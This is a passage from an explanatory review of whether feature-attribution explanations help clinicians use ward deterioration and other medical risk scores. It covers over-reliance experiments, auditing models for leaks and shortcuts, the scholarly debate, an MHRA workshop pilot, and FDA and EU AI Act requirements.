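These changes fit what clinicians ask for. In Rahman's interviews, nine of the 14 participants wanted the patient's history and other illnesses included, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, so the table might open only when someone taps the score. One nurse suggested placing the prediction above the observations so staff could read them together. Such a display makes the underlying facts easier to check, even for a doctor who ignores the last column, but the interviews don't show whether it improves decisions.

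### When an explanation makes checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggest why so many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

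They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the path to the suggested exit highlighted on the screen. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, which take a lot of work to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because following them took too much work. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

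Anyone can check a highlighted path through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A list of lab attributions doesn't show whether the patient will deteriorate by tomorrow, and the doctor has no quick way to find out, so for the forecast itself, the list doesn't meet Vasconcelos and colleagues' condition.

Showing the single feature that an alert depends on can help a doctor catch an error in it, such as a mistyped respiratory rate or a spoiled potassium sample. A doctor can't check 97 features before acting, but checking one may take a minute. This doesn't help if the feature is something the doctor can't check, such as a trend that the model calculated from a dozen old results.

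Vasconcelos and colleagues note that SHAP gives only a rough understanding of a model and doesn't necessarily show whether a prediction is true. They also used perfect explanations and a low-stakes game, so their results may not apply to medicine. Doctors have more to gain from being right than participants playing for 50 cents, but they also have less time.

Fok and Weld make a similar argument and compare 29 results from earlier experiments, looking for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The five clear successes all involved explanations that let people verify the answer, such as a highlighted path or a passage from a trusted text. None of the 18 results for feature importance, including one on sepsis treatment, was a clear success. The results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so their classification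 is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. Their standard for success is also demanding, since an explanation could prevent some errors without making the person and AI together better than either alone.

What clinicians do after a flag matters as well as whether they agree with the model. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, note that even a wrong diagnosis can prompt a test or an earlier follow-up that helps the patient. A doctor who believes a false alarm but repeats the lactate before doing anything else, for example, is misled only briefly. The paper adds that explanations may be useful for communicating with colleagues and patients.

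### Attributions as a developer's audit tool

Developers can use attributions differently, to learn what the model has learned in general. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* uses SHAP at three levels: a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a plot with one dot per patient showing how each feature's effect varies, and a chart for a single prediction. The first two are suited to looking for leaks and shortcuts.

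A leak is information in the training data that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. Suppose a model for predicting transfers to intensive care uses the number of blood gas tests in the past eight hours. If the database gives tests done on arrival in intensive care the time of the transfer request, the count partly reveals the outcome. The model will look extremely accurate in development, and the count will have an unusually large attribution. The model will lose that accuracy on the ward, where those tests haven't happened yet.

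A shortcut is a pattern that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. If one hospital reports urea in a different unit and also treats sicker patients, the model might use implausibly high urea values to identify the hospital. In a plot with one dot per patient, that hospital's patients would form a separate cluster. The developer can then correct the units, retrain the model and test it on patients from another hospital.

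Averaging makes random errors in the attributions matter less. If each bar has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the error in the average over n patients has a standard deviation of:

σ / √n

When the error in an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.15, a doctor may be unable to tell whether creatinine or respiratory rate contributed more to one alert. Averaging over 10,000 patients reduces that standard deviation to 0.0015.

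This works only if positive and negative errors can cancel. Importance charts usually average the absolute sizes of the bars, so that a feature that raises some scores and lowers others still ranks high. But this also keeps random errors from cancelling, so a feature with no effect would still average about 0.12, however many patients the developer includes. Adding a column of random numbers to the training data shows roughly how large a bar can be without meaning anything.

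Averaging attributions across patients doesn't cancel systematic errors. If the conditional rule credits urea with creatinine's effect on the prediction, it will do so for every patient with similar results. An average can also hide a shortcut that the model rarely uses. A feature that adds 2.0 to the log-odds of one patient in 200 and nothing to anyone else has an average attribution of 0.01, so the developer has to look at the largest individual values as well.

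Developers can tolerate more mistaken attributions than a doctor on call can. If an attribution wrongly suggests a leak, they may lose an afternoon's work, but they can test the suspicion by removing the feature, retraining the model and comparing its accuracy on later patients. The doctor has to decide about one patient within a few minutes, before there is an outcome to compare with the score.

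## Whether explanations for individual patients should be required

Critics of explanations mostly accept that developers can use them to look for leaks and shortcuts before release. The dispute is over whether regulators should require an explanation for each patient, when the doctor reading it may have only minutes to act.

### The case against a requirement

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations can help people understand a model in general but are a poor guide to a single prediction. An explanation shows what influenced the output, but the reader has to work out what that means and may get it wrong. Cinà, Röber and colleagues defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), but they call this risk "concrete" because users often can't tell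 whether an explanation makes sense for one case and so rely on intuition. A doctor who sees lactate at the top of the chart may conclude that the model has recognised poor circulation, because she would have reasoned that way herself. The model may instead have responded to the test being ordered. Ghassemi and her co-authors consider rigorous validation a more direct safeguard.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk by Ghassemi. She described research in which experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from a machine, yet the advice influenced them as much as it did non-experts. She also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula than when they saw no explanation. She argued that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it learned from a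 different population. She would use explanations to audit models for flaws and bias.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, say that post-hoc explanations give readers "ersatz understanding". They describe such an explanation as a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one. The imitation can't be perfect, since a perfect one would be the original model. The reasons it gives may therefore differ from the reasons for the prediction, even though the reader feels that she understands.

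This describes LIME well but TreeSHAP less well, because TreeSHAP averages the actual model's outputs instead of fitting a substitute. Doctors can still get a false sense of understanding from a correct Shapley value, for example if they wrongly take a value of 1.5 for lactate to mean that the score would fall by 1.5 if the lactate result were normal.

Babic and colleagues also doubt that explanations make anyone more accountable. After a mistake, an investigator would have to reconstruct what happened from approximations, perhaps several if the system has several opaque parts. They warn that users may combine an explanation with their existing beliefs into a convincing but false story. They argue that medicine is vulnerable to this, citing its long history of practices that doctors believed in and later abandoned.

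A legal requirement could also keep accurate models off the market because they are hard to explain. Babic and colleagues accept that this matters little when complex models barely outperform simple ones, as can happen with structured data and meaningful features. Lab results fit that description better than images or gene sequences do, so this objection is weaker for ward risk scores.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine already uses treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for decades before researchers discovered how it worked, and they were right to because it was effective. Babic and colleagues extend the comparison to what individual doctors know. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that the regulator approved it and that other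 experts have examined it. On this view, a doctor can trust a risk score for the same reasons. Regulators should also ask for trials of how clinicians perform with it, at least for higher-risk devices.

The comparison with drugs assumes that medical AI has been tested in clinical trials. Babic and colleagues themselves note that most medical AI had reached the American market by showing that it was substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. Such approval gives doctors much less reason for trust than a drug's approval does.

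### Contesting, justifying and checking a score

Amann and colleagues had already argued the opposite in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020). After considering technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives, they concluded that omitting explanations from clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine. Part of the concern is that a doctor remains responsible for a decision even if a machine prompted it. If she disagrees with a score of 97 and isn't told the reasons for it, she can only accept or ignore it.

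The clinician may also have to justify the decision to the patient. For the surgical patient, she could cite the high lactate and failing kidneys as reasons for intensive care without knowing how the model used them. But if she found the case borderline and followed a score that depended mainly on the time of night, it would be misleading to tell the patient that the lactate was the reason. She could discover this only from a faithful explanation of the score.

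Cinà and colleagues argue that the objection about single predictions applies mainly to images, where one pixel means nothing by itself and a highlighted kidney doesn't show that the model recognised a kidney. In a health record, a feature such as glucose or body mass index has a clear meaning. A clinician who finds a lab result worrying can see that the model treated it as harmless, and distrust the prediction for that reason. If she reports the problem, the hospital may discover a fault that affects other patients too.

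This answers part of the objection, because "lactate" is easier to interpret than a coloured patch on an X-ray. But the lactate bar may reflect the decision to order the test, or a normal value that the software filled in, and the label doesn't show either. The reply therefore works best for displays that also show whether and when someone measured the value.

Cinà and colleagues think it is misguided to compare AI with drugs. They point out that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. They consider AI closer to such a machine, since it can become unreliable when its input data change, rely on accidental correlations, or treat some groups of patients unfairly. They add that doctors should want to know why their treatments work, even where they currently manage without knowing.

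Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations are no substitute for evidence that a model is effective, but they argue that nobody has to choose between explanations and validation. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and can be out of date by the time they finish. An explanation could help researchers discard a clinically implausible model before they test it on patients.

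Even so, they do not ask for a strict legal requirement. They think the methods may not be mature enough, and suggest that regulators let developers choose a method but require them to justify the choice. The two sides therefore disagree more about the value of explanations than about whether the law should require one for every prediction.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues for models that people can read directly, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. She rejects the choice between an unexplained model and a post-hoc explanation. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote compares post-hoc explanation, reliance on proven accuracy, and readable design, and finds readable design the most promising.

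Babic and colleagues exempt readable models from their main criticism and consider them the best standard for some decisions. Their example is a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Patients competing for treatment deserve rules fixed in advance, even if those rules make the predictions somewhat less accurate. A deterioration score would raise the same issue if a hospital used it to allocate the last intensive care bed. A readable model removes doubts about whether an explanation matches how the model works, but the doctor still has to judge whether the factors behind a prediction are good reasons for it in her patient's case.

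### What validation can find without explanations

The practical disagreement is about whether explanations expose errors. Defenders expect them to, but clinicians in the experiments on wrong predictions gave little sign of using explanations that way, and none of those experiments included a deliberately false lab value. Critics propose validation instead, but it also has gaps.

Testing on past patients would not have revealed the danger in the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, because that pattern made its predictions more accurate. A trial of the model in use could reveal the harm, but only if it included enough patients with asthma. Suppose 2,000 people receive care guided by the model and 2,000 receive usual care, with 100 asthma patients in each group. If the model's advice raised their death rate from 3% to 6%, there would be about three extra deaths, too few to distinguish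 from chance. Researchers found the problem by reading the whole model's rules, so the case supports requiring developers to inspect their models, but not requiring an explanation for each patient.

Rare input errors are just as hard to find by validation. Suppose deterioration normally follows 9% of alerts, but one alert in 200 depends on a false value and concerns a patient whose risk is really 1.3%. The overall rate falls only to 8.96%, which no hospital would notice. A good average is therefore little evidence that a particular lactate result belongs to the patient being treated.

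An attribution chart can direct the doctor to the one value among 97 that is worth checking, though it doesn't show whether that value is wrong or out of date. Simpler tools can catch some of the same problems. Software can reject a respiratory rate of 162 without explaining the prediction, and printing the sample time lets the doctor see that a result is old.

Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request the model's output for different inputs, which they expect to build trust better than explanations do. The doctor could enter a normal lactate for the surgical patient and see the risk fall from 8.9% to 3.8%. She could then test a doubtful input and challenge the score, which is much of what defenders want from an explanation, and every number she saw would be an actual output of the model. She would still need to know which input to change, and nobody has shown that doctors on a busy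 ward would take the time.

On this evidence, there is a fairly good case for requiring developers to examine their models with attributions and for showing doctors the inputs. The case for requiring a list of attributions beside every score is weak, because nobody has shown that such lists help clinicians reject wrong predictions based on lab results.

### The MHRA expert group

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) brought regulators, clinicians and data scientists together to discuss these questions. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on the group's workshops and a small pilot study. The team trained three models to predict heart attacks from artificial patient records that imitate those of British general practices. They then used LIME to explain individual predictions from one of the models,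 a neural network.

In one workshop example, the network wrongly predicted with 97% confidence that a patient was at high risk. LIME attributed the prediction to age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a previous stroke and high weight. The group considered these clinically valid reasons, so nothing in the explanation indicated that the prediction was wrong.

In the pilot, eight clinicians from outside the group each judged ten artificial patients. They made a diagnosis from the record and named the features that had influenced them most. They then saw the network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. The network was right about eight patients, missed one at high risk and raised one false alarm.

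Before seeing the network's output, most clinicians were right about six of the ten patients, including all five at high risk, and too cautious about the other four, who were at low risk. The majority disagreed with the network about six patients and changed to its answer for five. One of those five was the high-risk patient the network had missed, so that change replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. If the majority kept their own answer for the network's false alarm, they ended with nine correct answers, one more than the network.

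Overall accuracy therefore improved, but the error the clinicians adopted was a dangerous one, because they came to regard a high-risk patient as safe. The regulators saw this as a sign of automation bias or poorly calibrated trust. All eight clinicians said the explanations had increased their confidence. Nobody saw the predictions without explanations, so the pilot doesn't show whether LIME contributed to the improvement or the error.

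The choice of model also gives some support to Rudin's argument. The neural network ranked a patient who had a heart attack as higher risk than one who did not 80% of the time, compared with 90% for logistic regression and 96% for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. LIME was used to explain the neural network, the least accurate of the three, even though logistic regression was more accurate and its weights could be read directly. The regulators favoured simpler models wherever their performance was comparable.

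The regulators showed little interest in why the model produced a given patient's result. They cared more about whether clinicians could use explanations safely and which features most affected the model's predictions overall. They also wanted the documentation to list the groups of patients for whom the model performs poorly.

Clinicians valued explanations of individual cases, especially when these matched their clinical knowledge. They found the LIME charts confusing and too slow to use in a busy clinic, although the data scientists had thought them simple. In the workshops, clinicians cared more about the model's overall performance and whether a regulator had approved it than about its technical workings, much as Babic and colleagues would expect. Alattal and colleagues recommend training for clinicians and treating AI only as support. These recommendations come from a working group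 and are not legal duties, even though the MHRA published them.

### What the FDA asks for

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance on the exemption, sets out four criteria that software must meet to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a lab result in the record. It must support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. Under Criterion 4, the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

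A deterioration alert can't meet Criterion 4, even with a chart. The FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an alert, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. It lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a regulated device. Regulation can also depend on how far ahead a program predicts. The FDA may not enforce device requirements for a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same program remains a device if it predicts an event within 24 hours.

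For less urgent software, a list of attributions would meet only part of the criterion. In the FDA's example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because clinicians can't see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations", which attributions could supply. It also fails because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or describe the data used to develop and test it. The FDA further recommends that the output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values for the clinician. If nobody measured a patient's lactate, that warning would be more useful than a bar showing lactate's attribution.

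According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's January 2026 revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from Criterion 3, which concerns supporting the clinician's judgement, to Criterion 4. The FDA kept its overall approach to urgent decisions and still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software may now offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, whereas it previously had to offer a list.

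The criterion determines which software is exempt from regulation, so it doesn't require the maker of a regulated alert to explain each score. The FDA is concerned with whether the alert is safe and effective.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is true of most such devices. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

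Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Neither article requires feature attributions.

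Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation using the AI must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient could invoke it over an emergency triage system, but probably not over a ward score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

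| Rule | Applies to a ward deterioration score? | Would a list of attributions be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, Criterion 4 | No exemption is available, because the decision is urgent | No. For less urgent software, it covers only the key variables |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, if the device needs outside assessment | No. It may help users interpret a score, but they also need accuracy figures and known limits |
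| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, on the same condition | No. Staff also need training and the power to override the score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not, unless the use is in Annex III | No. It describes the score, while the patient is entitled to an explanation of the decision |

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. It postponed the duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, and those for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Taylor Wessing gives no separate date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties on manufacturers. The European Parliament and Council explain in the regulation's preamble that technical standards and national supervision were behind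 schedule, which made compliance harder than expected.

Manufacturers wanted to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone, but *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, reports that they did not get this exemption. They may still get something close to it, because the Omnibus lets the European Commission limit duties under the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed revising device law so that the Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. Articles 13 and 14 could therefore change for ward risk scores before they take effect.
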